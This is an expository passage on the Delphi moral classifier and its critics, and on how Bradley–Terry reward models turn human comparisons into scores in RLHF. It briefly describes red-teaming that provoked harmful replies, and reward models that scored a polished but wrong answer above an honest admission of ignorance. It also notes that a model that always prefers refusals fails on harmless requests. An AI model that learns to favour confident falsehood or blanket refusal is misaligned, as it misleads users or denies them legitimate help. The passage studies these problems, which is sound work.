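Some results in the same study don't fit a general resemblance between Delphi and young, liberal Americans. Delphi condemned all five stories about disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it, although people who base their ethics on autonomy and harm usually tolerate such acts. It also accepted pulling a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one worker instead of five, although it had rejected harm for the greater good on the questionnaire. It rejected pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, along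 with eight other sacrifices of this kind. The general resemblance is plausible, but the questionnaires do not predict Delphi's verdict on a particular case very well.

### "It's wrong" and "most people say it's wrong"

The most debated question was whether Delphi is normative. Talat and colleagues argue that moral judgments are inherently prescriptive because they rank ways the world could be. If so, a system built to return moral judgments is normative whatever its developers intended.

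The critics also cite the developers' language, with uneven results. They argue that a descriptive model needs no "moral textbook", but any model that learns from examples needs examples, whatever its developers call them. The developers' stated ambitions are stronger evidence. In a passage that Nautilus quotes, Jiang and colleagues call for "endowing machines with the ability to make moral decisions in real-world situations", which goes well beyond describing opinion. A footnote in the 2021 response gives an even better example. The preprint had marked some of Delphi's answers as approximately correct in the opinion of three of its authors. One was "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee while pregnant, although, as Talat and colleagues point out, the medical advice is moderation. If Delphi only describes what people think, its developers' own views on coffee have no bearing on whether an answer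 is correct.

Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing Delphi to an opinion survey. The World Values Survey has collected moral views from thousands of people since 1981 and reports the dominant answers by country or region, but its staff would deny endorsing them. On this account, Delphi's outputs should be read the same way. Claiming that people should follow those outputs requires a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues do not offer.

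The comparison with a survey fails because Delphi's answers take a different form. A survey about the hospital lie would report something like "70% of American respondents considered the lie acceptable", which a woman who thinks the lie is wrong can accept without changing her mind. Delphi would answer "it's okay", which she has to reject. By Jiang and colleagues' own definitions, Delphi's answer is prescriptive, since they classify "people think abandoning babies is bad" as a descriptive claim and "abandoning babies is bad" as a prescriptive one.

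In Delphi's defence, a sentence can report a rule without endorsing it if the context makes that clear. A guide who tells tourists "you must take off your shoes here" is describing the temple's custom, whatever he believes. The demonstration's disclaimer and terms provided such context, but Delphi's answers can appear without it. A screenshot shows only "it's okay", and another program that uses Delphi receives only a class and a phrase. Printing "most of our annotators would call this okay", with an estimated share, would remove most of the ambiguity. Jiang and colleagues list predictions that spread confidence over conflicting judgments as future work.

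That wording would not fully satisfy Talat and colleagues, who also say that such a model cannot avoid reinforcing norms. Reports of opinion probably do influence opinion. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to say that others should avoid an act if they believed that most people avoid it. But surveys influence people in the same way, and Talat and colleagues treat surveys as a legitimate way to describe a population's morals. Influence therefore can't be what makes Delphi normative, and the form of its answers is a better reason for calling it that.

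Another question is how others use Delphi's answers. Jiang and colleagues reject prescriptive use "for human decision making", but this leaves out decisions by machines. In one of their own experiments, Delphi helped a story-writing program choose among candidate sentences by favouring the morally positive ones. The choice is harmless, but it treats a predicted verdict as a reason to prefer one sentence over another. Fraser and colleagues question that step in general, arguing that knowing 70% of annotators approve of an act and 30% don't doesn't tell anyone what a machine should do. They point to the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars, in which most participants would rather have the car hit overweight people than athletes. This preference describes the participants, but nobody should program a car to follow it.

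### Averages and the weight of an ox

Talat and colleagues argue that averaging moral judgments is a category error because moral questions have no answer that anyone can check. They contrast these questions with a competition to guess the weight of an ox, which the statistician Francis Galton reported on in 1907. The average guess was very close to the ox's true weight. They add that majorities have often been wrong. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against the Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could inherit those views.

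Jiang and colleagues answer with a similar analogy. They suggest that if objective moral truths exist, combining many people's judgments may bring us closer to them, as averaging many guesses gives a better estimate of the number of marbles in a jar.

Averaging improves guesses only under certain conditions, which the mathematician Condorcet worked out for yes/no questions in the eighteenth century. Suppose each judge is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority of three judges is then right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65, and a majority of 101 judges with probability of about 0.98. If each judge is right with probability 0.4, these figures fall to about 0.35 and 0.02. Adding judges therefore helps when individuals tend to be right, but makes the majority less reliable when a shared prejudice makes them tend to be wrong.

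Nobody can check which case applies to a moral question without already knowing the answer. Jiang and colleagues also say that models like Delphi are prone to their annotators' shared prejudices, and the marble analogy fails when prejudices are shared. The analogy shows that a realist could use the method, but it gives no reason to trust the results on the questions where trust matters most.

### Conflicting judgments and reflective equilibrium

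Talat and colleagues also see a contradiction in wanting both diverse judgments and a single model of ethics. A description of people's opinions should include conflicting judgments. But they argue that such judgments are "incommensurable" as prescriptions, so a model that draws on all of them would have to contradict itself.

Jiang and colleagues call this argument mistaken, and they are right on the narrow point. Reflective equilibrium, the method that Rawls made standard in moral philosophy, starts from judgments that conflict. A person takes the moral judgments she is most confident in, looks for principles that would explain them, and finds that some do not fit. She then revises either the judgment or the principle until the two agree. In the "wide" version, which Norman Daniels described in 1979, she also tests both against rival theories and other background beliefs. The method is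 designed to resolve contradictions such as believing both that lying is always wrong and that the hospital visitor did nothing wrong.

Jiang and colleagues concede, however, that Delphi "does not resolve inconsistencies in exactly the way these theories require". This is a large gap, because Delphi has no principles that anyone could revise, and its training fits all the judgments as well as it can, without dropping one because it conflicts with another. In a test by Fraser and colleagues that shows the resulting inconsistency, Delphi's ten prompts scored 3.5 out of 10 on the statement that an action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition, but 10 out of 10 on the statement that an action can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures. Reflective equilibrium can reach a consistent ethics from inconsistent starting points, but it does so through revision, which Delphi's training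 leaves out.

Allen and Karlan had raised a related complaint in their Carnegie Council article. The first preprint dismissed the application of ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic" and chose a bottom-up approach over a top-down one. Allen and Karlan wrote that the terms "bottom-up" and "top-down" came from two decades of scholarship on machine ethics that the preprint did not mention, including arguments that neither approach is enough alone. Allen had an interest in the matter because he co-wrote *Moral Machines* (2009) with Wendell Wallach, but the complaint was fair. The 2022 revision cites the book, adds the philosopher Regina Rini as a co-author and states that machines need both approaches.

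The journal version adds Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Given "mass genocide for greater good", the system rewrites the phrase in several ways, splits it into parts and gets Delphi's verdict on each. It also applies Gert's rules, such as "do not kill", to the same parts. It then marks contradictory pairs of verdicts and searches for the set with the fewest conflicts. The other verdicts outweigh Delphi's positive verdict on "achieve a greater good", so the final answer is negative. According to Jiang and colleagues, the system was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged trick questions from the demonstration and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

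Combining Delphi with Gert's rules is closer to Rawls's method than Delphi alone, and a reader can trace which rule or verdict decided the case. But while the rules can overrule Delphi's verdicts, the system never rewrites a rule, however many verdicts conflict with it. The researchers also chose the rules, which gives them back some of the discretion that the bottom-up approach was meant to remove.

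### Who answers for a verdict

A crowdworker who calls an act wrong can defend the judgment or change her mind. Talat and colleagues argue that training takes her judgment out of her control and uses it to produce verdicts on cases she never saw. These verdicts are presented with the authority of common sense, but no person or company holds them as its own view. If a developer built such a model into an automated system, the people it affected would have trouble finding anyone to argue with. European data protection law lets people contest some automated decisions, but they can hardly use that right against a moral prediction hidden inside the software.

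Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi "should not be used as an independent moral authority", that people should decide whether and how to apply its output, and that governments should regulate misuse. In the 2025 version, they take a softer position, writing that Delphi is not yet ready for such a role and that theorists and society should debate whether a better successor might one day advise people directly.

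The warning is sincere, but it depends on users not treating Delphi the way its design encourages. Allen and Karlan observe in the Carnegie Council article that Delphi's makers named it after an oracle and first billed it as a moral machine. Allen and Karlan also worry that less adversarial visitors would miss its flaws and trust it. Jiang and colleagues share part of this worry, noting that most people are at risk of reading intentions into a model's text. In a 2025 user study, participants questioned Delphi through a web page or a humanlike robot, and rated both forms highly for moral competence. These ratings don't prove that anyone would follow Delphi's advice, but they suggest that a warning would have to overcome a good deal of trust.

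The response to Delphi's demonstration also counts against the claim that nobody is accountable. Critics knew whom to blame, the institute changed the website within days, and the developers answered objections in print. This was possible because Delphi was public, had named authors and showed its verdicts. The critique is stronger against a moral classifier inside another product, where users never see the verdicts.

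Talat and colleagues would avoid the problem by not building such models. They point out that a seat belt protects passengers without understanding ethics, and argue that developers can make AI safer in the same way. This works for devices with one function, but less well for a chat assistant. If a woman asks the assistant whether she was wrong to lie to her sick friend, someone could criticise a frank reply, a soothing one or a refusal to discuss it. Developers still have to choose how it responds, even if they never train a moral classifier.

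### What a label claims

All of these disputes depend on what the labels in the Norm Bank mean, and some of the labels are not obviously moral. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "it's bad", which is a matter of health. It gives the answer "you shouldn't" on coffee both for Mormons, who have a religious rule about it, and for pregnant women. Even "Should I do my homework?" may be a question about the speaker's wishes, goals or obligations.

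Jiang and colleagues reply that they included social conventions deliberately, because recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent line between conventions and morals. That explains why the data contain conventions but doesn't excuse poor predictions about them. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over his Caesar salad. People had rated such behaviour at about 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 wrong and none of them discretionary. It missed a difference in seriousness that people see, wherever the line between conventions and morals lies.

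Delphi's phrases also serve different purposes. "It's dangerous" is a warning about risk, "it's expected" describes a convention, "it's gross" expresses a reaction and "you shouldn't" is advice. The three classes put all of them on a single scale from bad to good.

Philosophers disagree about what even the plain label "wrong" expresses. On one view, an annotator who labels the hospital lie "wrong" expresses a belief, which is true or false in the same way as a belief about the friend's illness. On the expressivist view, developed by Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, she expresses an attitude. For Blackburn, this is roughly disapproval that she is ready to press on others. For Gibbard, it is acceptance of norms under which guilt and resentment over the lie make sense.

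If "wrong" only reported the speaker's disapproval, a colleague who chose "okay" could agree that the speaker disapproves, and the two would have nothing to argue about. Expressivists hold that "wrong" expresses disapproval rather than reporting it, so the two clash in attitude. Expressivism has a well-known difficulty with sentences such as "If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong". Someone with no objection to lying can accept this sentence, so its first "wrong" can't express disapproval. Blackburn and Gibbard have each offered solutions, and Blackburn argues that an expressivist can still call moral judgments true or false.

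Jiang and colleagues claim that their method is neutral on whether some moral claims are true regardless of whether anyone agrees with them. Realists, who think some are, can take the pooled judgments as a step towards the truth, while anti-realists, who deny it, can take them as a first approximation of the material from which people construct morality.

The claim of neutrality holds for the data and the predictions. On all of these theories, it is a fact that seven of ten annotators chose "okay", and the forecast that the next ten will divide in about the same way is also factual. The claim is weaker when the total is used to decide what is right. A realist can treat a majority as evidence if the judges are reliable enough, but the data cannot test that assumption. An expressivist has only a spread of attitudes, and an attitude is not better supported because it is common. She can still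 call the majority mistaken, but in doing so she takes a moral stand of her own, so the neutral method gives her only a description.

The critics also take a contested position on the nature of morality. Talat and colleagues say that moral questions, unlike questions about an ox's weight, have no single empirically verifiable answer. Many moral realists would agree that moral answers can't be verified empirically but still hold that some moral questions have one right answer.

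The theories also differ on how to interpret Delphi's output. If moral sentences state beliefs, "it's okay" is true or false no matter what produced it. If they express attitudes, somebody has to have the attitude, and Delphi only estimates what other people's would be. Its "it's okay" then looks like a moral judgment that nobody has made. "Most of our annotators would call this okay" avoids the problem, because it is true or false on either theory and someone who thinks the lie was wrong can accept it.

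## How does a reward model turn comparisons into a score?

The Bradley–Terry model gives meaning to a reward model's score for a reply, such as 1.3. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for ranking things that people have compared two at a time.

### From a choice to a score

Call the soothing reply to the hospital visitor A and the frank reply B, and write r(A) and r(B) for their scores. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers A:

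P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. Scores of 1.3 and 0.4 differ by 0.9, which gives a probability of 0.71. A difference of 3 gives 0.95.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the gap between two scores, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A gap of 0.41 is equivalent to about 70 Elo points.

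The reward model is a language model with a different last step. Developers remove the part that gives probabilities for the next word and replace it with one that produces a single number. They then train the model on pairs of replies, using this loss for each pair:

loss = −ln P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

The reward model uses the same cross-entropy loss as the moral classifier, applied to which reply the annotator chose. Each choice pushes the chosen reply's score up and the other's down, with a strength of one minus the probability the model gave that choice. If the model gave reply A a probability of 0.95 and the annotator picked A, the push is only 0.05. If the annotator picked B, the push is 0.95, raising B's score and lowering A's.

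Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose A over B, and P is the model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers A. In training, each choice of A widens the gap between the two scores with a strength of 1 − P, and each choice of B narrows it with a strength of P. These effects balance when 60 × (1 − P) = 40 × P, which gives P = 0.6 and a gap of 0.41. The average loss is 0.673 at that gap, compared with 0.693 when the scores are equal and 0.927 at a gap of 2, so an overconfident model can do worse than one that scores A and B equally.

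Developers seldom have 100 choices for the same pair, and often have only one. Fitted alone, a single choice of A would widen the gap without limit, but the gap stays moderate because the same parameters also have to fit thousands of other pairs and developers usually stop after one pass through the data. The model's estimate for the soothing and frank replies therefore depends mostly on annotators' choices between similar replies.

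### What the formula leaves out

Annotators compare only replies to the same question, so the data don't show how scores for one question relate to scores for another. A developer could add 5 to the score of every reply to the visitor's question and subtract 5 from the score of every reply to a question about tax, and the predicted choices would not change. A trained model does place the two sets of replies relative to each other, but no comparison has tested that placement.

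The missing zero point matters most for moral questions. Suppose another visitor asks the assistant how to hide a diagnosis from her friend so that the friend won't change her will. Both replies offer a workable plan, and 60 of 100 annotators prefer the better organised one. The gap in scores is 0.41, the same as for two kind and sensible replies to the first visitor with the same 60–40 split. Annotators who gave verdicts could have labelled both plans "wrong", and a classifier could learn that, but the comparison only records which plan each annotator thought was better.

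If the assistant had also written a refusal, annotators might have preferred it to both plans, and the reward model could have learned from those comparisons to score the refusal higher. Even then, the score would have no threshold below which a reply counts as wrong.

Two papers before InstructGPT also set zero by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to average zero because training leaves the rewards' position "underdetermined". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its rewards so that human-written summaries averaged zero. In that paper, a score of zero means roughly "as good as the average human-written summary". The shift is one constant for the whole dataset, so it does not set a separate standard for each text.

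RLHF doesn't need scores with a fixed zero point, because training the assistant depends only on how possible replies to the same question score relative to one another. The lack of a zero point becomes a problem when the score is used to decide whether a reply is good enough to show a user. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that it is hard to set a reliable acceptance threshold for scores trained this way.

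The formula also assumes that one number per reply is enough. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can fit their choices. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the Bradley–Terry model also assumes that each reply's quality varies randomly around its score, with a spread of the same shape and size for every reply. A 60–40 split therefore produces the same score gap whether the annotators are mildly interested or divided into two camps who feel strongly.

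### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, not language models, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds to judge each pair. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward.

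Comparisons sometimes worked better than exact scores even without human inconsistency. In one experiment, a program that had access to the true reward replaced the human, and the reward model learned from either the program's comparisons or its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

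Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and collected 64,832 comparisons. They aimed for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired annotators because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. In earlier research, annotators had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators to agree with them and kept checking that they did. The "human preferences" in this dataset are therefore largely the team's own.

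"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested its reward models on summaries of news articles, which the models had not been trained on. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with the annotators about which summary was better 66.5% of the time, almost as often as two annotators agreed with each other (66.9%). The smaller model did so 62.4% of the time. On held-out Reddit summaries, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8.

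Stiennon and colleagues thought that judging a summary was fairly straightforward. They warned that for tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour, researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard, and developers should hire annotators from the groups the technology affects. OpenAI soon faced such tasks with InstructGPT, whose users could ask for anything.

About 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, ranked InstructGPT's replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a screening test that selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. The contractors had to work out what the user wanted, skip requests that were too unclear, and take truthfulness and possible harm into account. When these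 aims conflicted during training, helpfulness to the user came first. Each ranking of four replies produced six comparisons, and each ranking of nine produced 36.

The developers divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and predicted the choices of the fifth, repeating this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% on the annotators whose choices the models had learned from and 69.6% on the others. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of particular annotators. But all the annotators came from the same two suppliers, so the test does not show how well the models would predict the public's choices.

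*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the equivalent project at the AI company Anthropic. Most of the data came from US workers on Mechanical Turk, which also supplied Delphi's raters. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues selected workers who wrote well and had interesting conversations, expecting them to judge replies well too. They deliberately left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" to the workers' intuition and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of checking. The objection to averaging in Delphi's case applies here too.

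Workers could mark how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A 60–40 split in this dataset therefore includes only people who had at least some preference.

Bai and colleagues checked how often people preferred the higher-scoring reply at each size of score gap, using held-out comparisons. A reward model trained only on helpfulness followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. The predicted probabilities are therefore usable, at least for replies similar to the training data and annotators similar to the workers. On a separate set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward models chose the better reply 86% of the time, against a reported human average of 75%.

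The reward models made few confident mistakes, and all of them were failures to reward honesty. In the worst case, someone asked how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a web search. In the other, it gave a polished explanation with errors, which the reward models scored much higher.

### Where moral judgment enters

Nearly half of InstructGPT's requests were for a piece of writing, and others were for ideas, summaries or facts. Moral judgment affects the comparisons mainly through harmful requests, refusals and tone.

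InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons in which annotators put helpfulness first, which favoured replies that did what the user asked even when the request was dangerous. The developers had considered harmful requests before labelling began, but said they chose this order to avoid difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. In the final evaluation, they reversed the order and told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the developers "really care about".

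The annotators also gave InstructGPT's replies yes/no labels such as "Gives harmful advice", "Denigrates a protected class" and "Expresses moral judgment". These labels apply to single replies, and the loss uses only comparisons, so they had no effect on the score. The developers had also tried a general label for "potentially harmful" replies but dropped it because annotators had to speculate about how people would use the text. The label "Expresses moral judgment" records only whether a reply takes a moral position, so it would apply both to a reply that tells the visitor she was wrong to lie and to one that tells her she was right.

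Bai and colleagues collected judgments of helpfulness and harm separately. In the helpfulness task, workers asked the assistant for help and chose the "more helpful and honest" reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the "more harmful" reply, which then counted as the worse one. The helpfulness task produced about 118,000 comparisons and red-teaming about 44,000.

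The visitor's question would have gone into the helpfulness task. The instructions told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but this referred to lies by the assistant. A worker who thinks the visitor did nothing wrong can honestly choose the reply that says so.

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. A likely reason is that people tend to prefer the fuller answer when a request is harmless and the refusal when it is harmful, so a model trained on only one kind of request favors the same kind of response for both. Reward models trained on a mixture did well on both tasks, and the performance of larger models depended less on the exact proportions.

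Bai and colleagues also regretted how they had set up red-teaming. Each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so it got worse as it went on. This helped find bad behaviour but gave the reward model few examples of an assistant handling a difficult conversation well. They recommended that others continue from the better reply.

Tone appears less often in these instructions. It comes up in an InstructGPT label for replies that are "inappropriate for customer assistant" and in Bai and colleagues' invitation to provoke toxic language. Otherwise, whether an assistant should lecture, console or stay neutral depended on which reply the annotators preferred.

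### Reward models since 2025

The Bradley–Terry loss is still a standard component of reward models, but some newer designs also explain their judgments in writing. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* contrasts models that output only a score with generative reward models, which write a critique of a reply before judging it. Some generative models are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length first. A developer can read in the critique, for instance, that the model marked down the frank reply for being cold, but the written reason may not be what determined the score.

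Reward models that reason before judging take longer to run, and many of them have to read two replies at once. Finding the best of 16 replies takes 16 scores from an ordinary reward model, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 judgments. Models that critique one reply at a time avoid these pairwise comparisons, but training them often requires people to rate individual replies, which is expensive.

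*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model to make the comparisons for harmlessness. Given two replies and a written principle, the model picked the reply that fitted the principle better, and the developers trained a reward model on its choices. People's moral judgment enters mainly through the principles, which a reader can examine and dispute more easily than thousands of separate choices. The reward model still learns from pairs, so its score still has no fixed zero.

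Developers can also have an AI judge answer questions about a single reply. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes such a prompt for harmlessness. The judge considers whether the reply is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it provides "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care", then answers yes or no to whether the reply is harmful. Like Delphi's answers, this is a verdict, but it applies to a reply instead of an act. The question about modesty and care also makes tone an explicit criterion.

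The same source includes a prompt for comparing answers on Reddit, in which the judge has to predict which answer readers are more likely to upvote. That task is purely descriptive, whereas the harmlessness prompt is normative because the judge has to give their own view.

A rubric extends the idea to a longer list of criteria, each worth a set number of points, and a judge checks the reply against each one. A rubric does have a zero, since a reply that meets none of the criteria gets no points, and its writer can decide how many points are enough. Rubrics work well when experts can list what a good answer contains. For the hospital visitor, someone would first have to decide whether "assures her that she did nothing wrong" should add or subtract points. That brings back the top-down choice of values that Delphi's developers wanted to avoid.

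*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes a compromise called OPRM. The model gives each reply a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The predicted preference is the probability that the chosen reply's rating is higher than the other's. For example, if the soothing reply is certain to get a 3, and the frank reply has an even chance of a 2 or a 4, the model predicts a 0.5 probability that the soothing reply is preferred. Unlike a single score, the rating probabilities show that opinion about the frank reply is divided.

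The same work compares OPRM with other reward models and with general language models used as judges. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (single score) | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (single score, Bradley–Terry) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
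| DeepSeek-GRM-27B (critique, then score) | 86.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o (general model as judge) | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 |
| OPRM-Qwen2.5-32B (probabilities over ratings) | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 |

RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety. PPE has one part based on people's votes between chatbot answers and another based on questions with known answers. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Some models' training data overlapped with RewardBench, so *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also reports averages that exclude RewardBench. The overlap may explain why the Skywork model leads on RewardBench but comes last, or nearly last, on RMB and both parts of PPE.

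The two DeepSeek models are the same size, and neither is better overall. With RewardBench excluded, the one that writes critiques averages 64.5 and the plain Bradley–Terry model averages 64.3. On the same average, OPRM leads GPT-4o by a modest 2.3 points. GPT-4o is a general model from 2024 and is now several generations old, and the table has no comparable results for the models companies use today.

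Overall benchmark scores are a poor measure of a reward model's moral judgment. In RewardBench's safety items, the better reply usually refuses a dangerous or offensive request, but sometimes it answers a harmless request that only sounds dangerous. A reward model that always prefers refusals would fail the second kind. If safety counted for a quarter of a benchmark's average, a model with 95% on everything else and 80% on safety would still score about 91%. Readers would need the separate safety scores, preferably split between the two kinds of item, to see the weakness.

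OPRM's developers also tried to supply the missing zero point by labeling individual replies "good", "normal" or "bad". Excluding RewardBench, the average score rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points across four model sizes. A small gain is to be expected, because tests on pairs measure only which reply scores higher and would not detect whether a model had learned where "bad" begins.

### Accuracy on pairs and Delphi's 92.8%

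InstructGPT's reward models predicted held-out annotators' choices 69.6% of the time, and Delphi's headline accuracy is 92.8%. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that Delphi is the better model. A reward model's prediction counts as correct when it gives the higher score to the reply an annotator chose, while Delphi's answer counts as correct when at least two of three raters find its phrase plausible.

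Suppose people divide 60–40 on every question. An ideal reward model always scores the majority's preferred reply higher, so it matches a randomly chosen annotator only 60% of the time. Now suppose that 60% of people would call an act "okay" themselves, but 90% would accept "it's okay" as a plausible answer. An ideal Delphi answers "it's okay", and at least two of three raters accept this about 97% of the time. People disagree equally in both cases, and neither model makes an avoidable mistake.

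Delphi's 80.4% on three classes is a closer comparison, since it also requires a match with an annotator's label. But always choosing the most common class would score 40.6% on that test, while guessing at random between two replies would score 50%. Delphi's test items are short descriptions of acts, many of them uncontroversial, whereas InstructGPT's annotators often had to choose between replies that the same model had written to the same request. A lower score on such pairs may only mean that the replies were hard to tell apart.

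## What happens to disagreement and error in a reward model?

The Bradley–Terry model gives each reply a single score for all annotators and treats any choice of the lower-scored reply as chance. If 60% of annotators prefer one reply and 40% prefer the other, the gap between the two fitted scores is the same whether the 40% misread a reply or wanted something different from an assistant.

### An allowance for slips

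The formula expects few mistakes when two options are far apart. At a score gap of 5, an annotator should pick the lower-scoring option less than 1% of the time. Real people also press the wrong key when the choice is easy, so Christiano and colleagues, in their work on robots and Atari games, assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers fall on each side, so the predicted probability becomes:

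P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

With an allowance for annotator error, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers a given clip stays between 0.05 and 0.95. Suppose the reward model scores one clip 5 points above another and an annotator picks the lower-scoring one. Under the plain formula, that label pushes the two scores together with a strength of 0.99, close to the maximum. With the allowance, the strength is 0.11, because a mistake is now the more likely explanation.

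The allowance for error does little about disagreement. When raters consistently split 60–40, the gap between the two scores is now 0.45 instead of 0.41, and the model still uses the same scores for everyone.

### How often annotators agree

Later teams measured how often people made the same choice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, had annotators pick the best of four samples, so random guessing would match another person's choice 25% of the time. A researcher and an annotator agreed 44% of the time when judging sentiment and 38% when judging summaries of Reddit posts.

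Most later projects asked for a choice between two replies, where guessing gives 50%. Besides the summarisation and InstructGPT projects, the table includes *Safe RLHF* (2023), which compares one overall question with separate questions about helpfulness and safety, and *RMB* (2024), which presents the benchmark of that name.

| Data | Who made the choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Two annotators | 72% |
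| Summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Two annotators who had passed screening | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Two annotators who had not been screened | 77.3% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall question | Crowdworkers | 61.7% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | Crowdworkers | 69.0% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | Crowdworkers | 66.5% |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | Students | 70% |
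| *RMB*, harmlessness | Students | 86% |

An agreement rate of 72% could arise in several ways. Each annotator might have an 83% chance of picking the favourite in every pair, since 0.83² + 0.17² is about 0.72. Or everyone might agree on 44% of the pairs and guess on the rest. Stiennon and colleagues found evidence against the second explanation. When they took the most common choice of three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Combining guesses would not have raised agreement, while the first explanation predicts about 78% if researchers choose as annotators do. Most pairs therefore seem to have a real favourite. But the 17% of choices that go against it could be mistakes or sincere preferences for the other summary, and the agreement rates can't distinguish the two.

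The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed. Some of the higher agreement after discussion must come from noticing things they had overlooked, but people who discuss a case also persuade each other, so the increase does not measure error alone.

Removing suspect labels did not help much either. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still worth keeping, and that leaving out the annotators who agreed least brought no improvement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers a possible reason. Using PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm, it compares how much each person's answers vary within a theme with how much random answers would vary. Most people were more consistent than chance, and inconsistency varied smoothly from person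 to person, with no separate group of careless annotators to remove.

Some disagreement comes from how the question is worded. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement rose by five to seven percentage points when crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately. Anyone giving one overall answer must decide how much a small risk counts against a useful reply, and people decide this differently. The agreement rate also depends on more than moral content. Agreement on harmlessness was 86% in *RMB*, whose annotators received a list of key points for each request, but agreement on safety was 66.5% in *Safe RLHF*.

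*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a small study, collected both kinds of label on the same replies, with pairs of annotators judging 119 examples. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Their agreement on which of two replies was better was 0.72, counting half a point when only one of them called a tie. The higher figure for acceptability doesn't necessarily show that verdicts are more reliable, because two people will often agree by default if most replies are acceptable. For example, two annotators who each accepted 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time.

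### How many labels are wrong?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to find out why annotators disagree. It uses individual annotators' labels from two datasets whose labels had been public only in combined form. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of replies, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, with three to five people scoring each reply from 1 to 5. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

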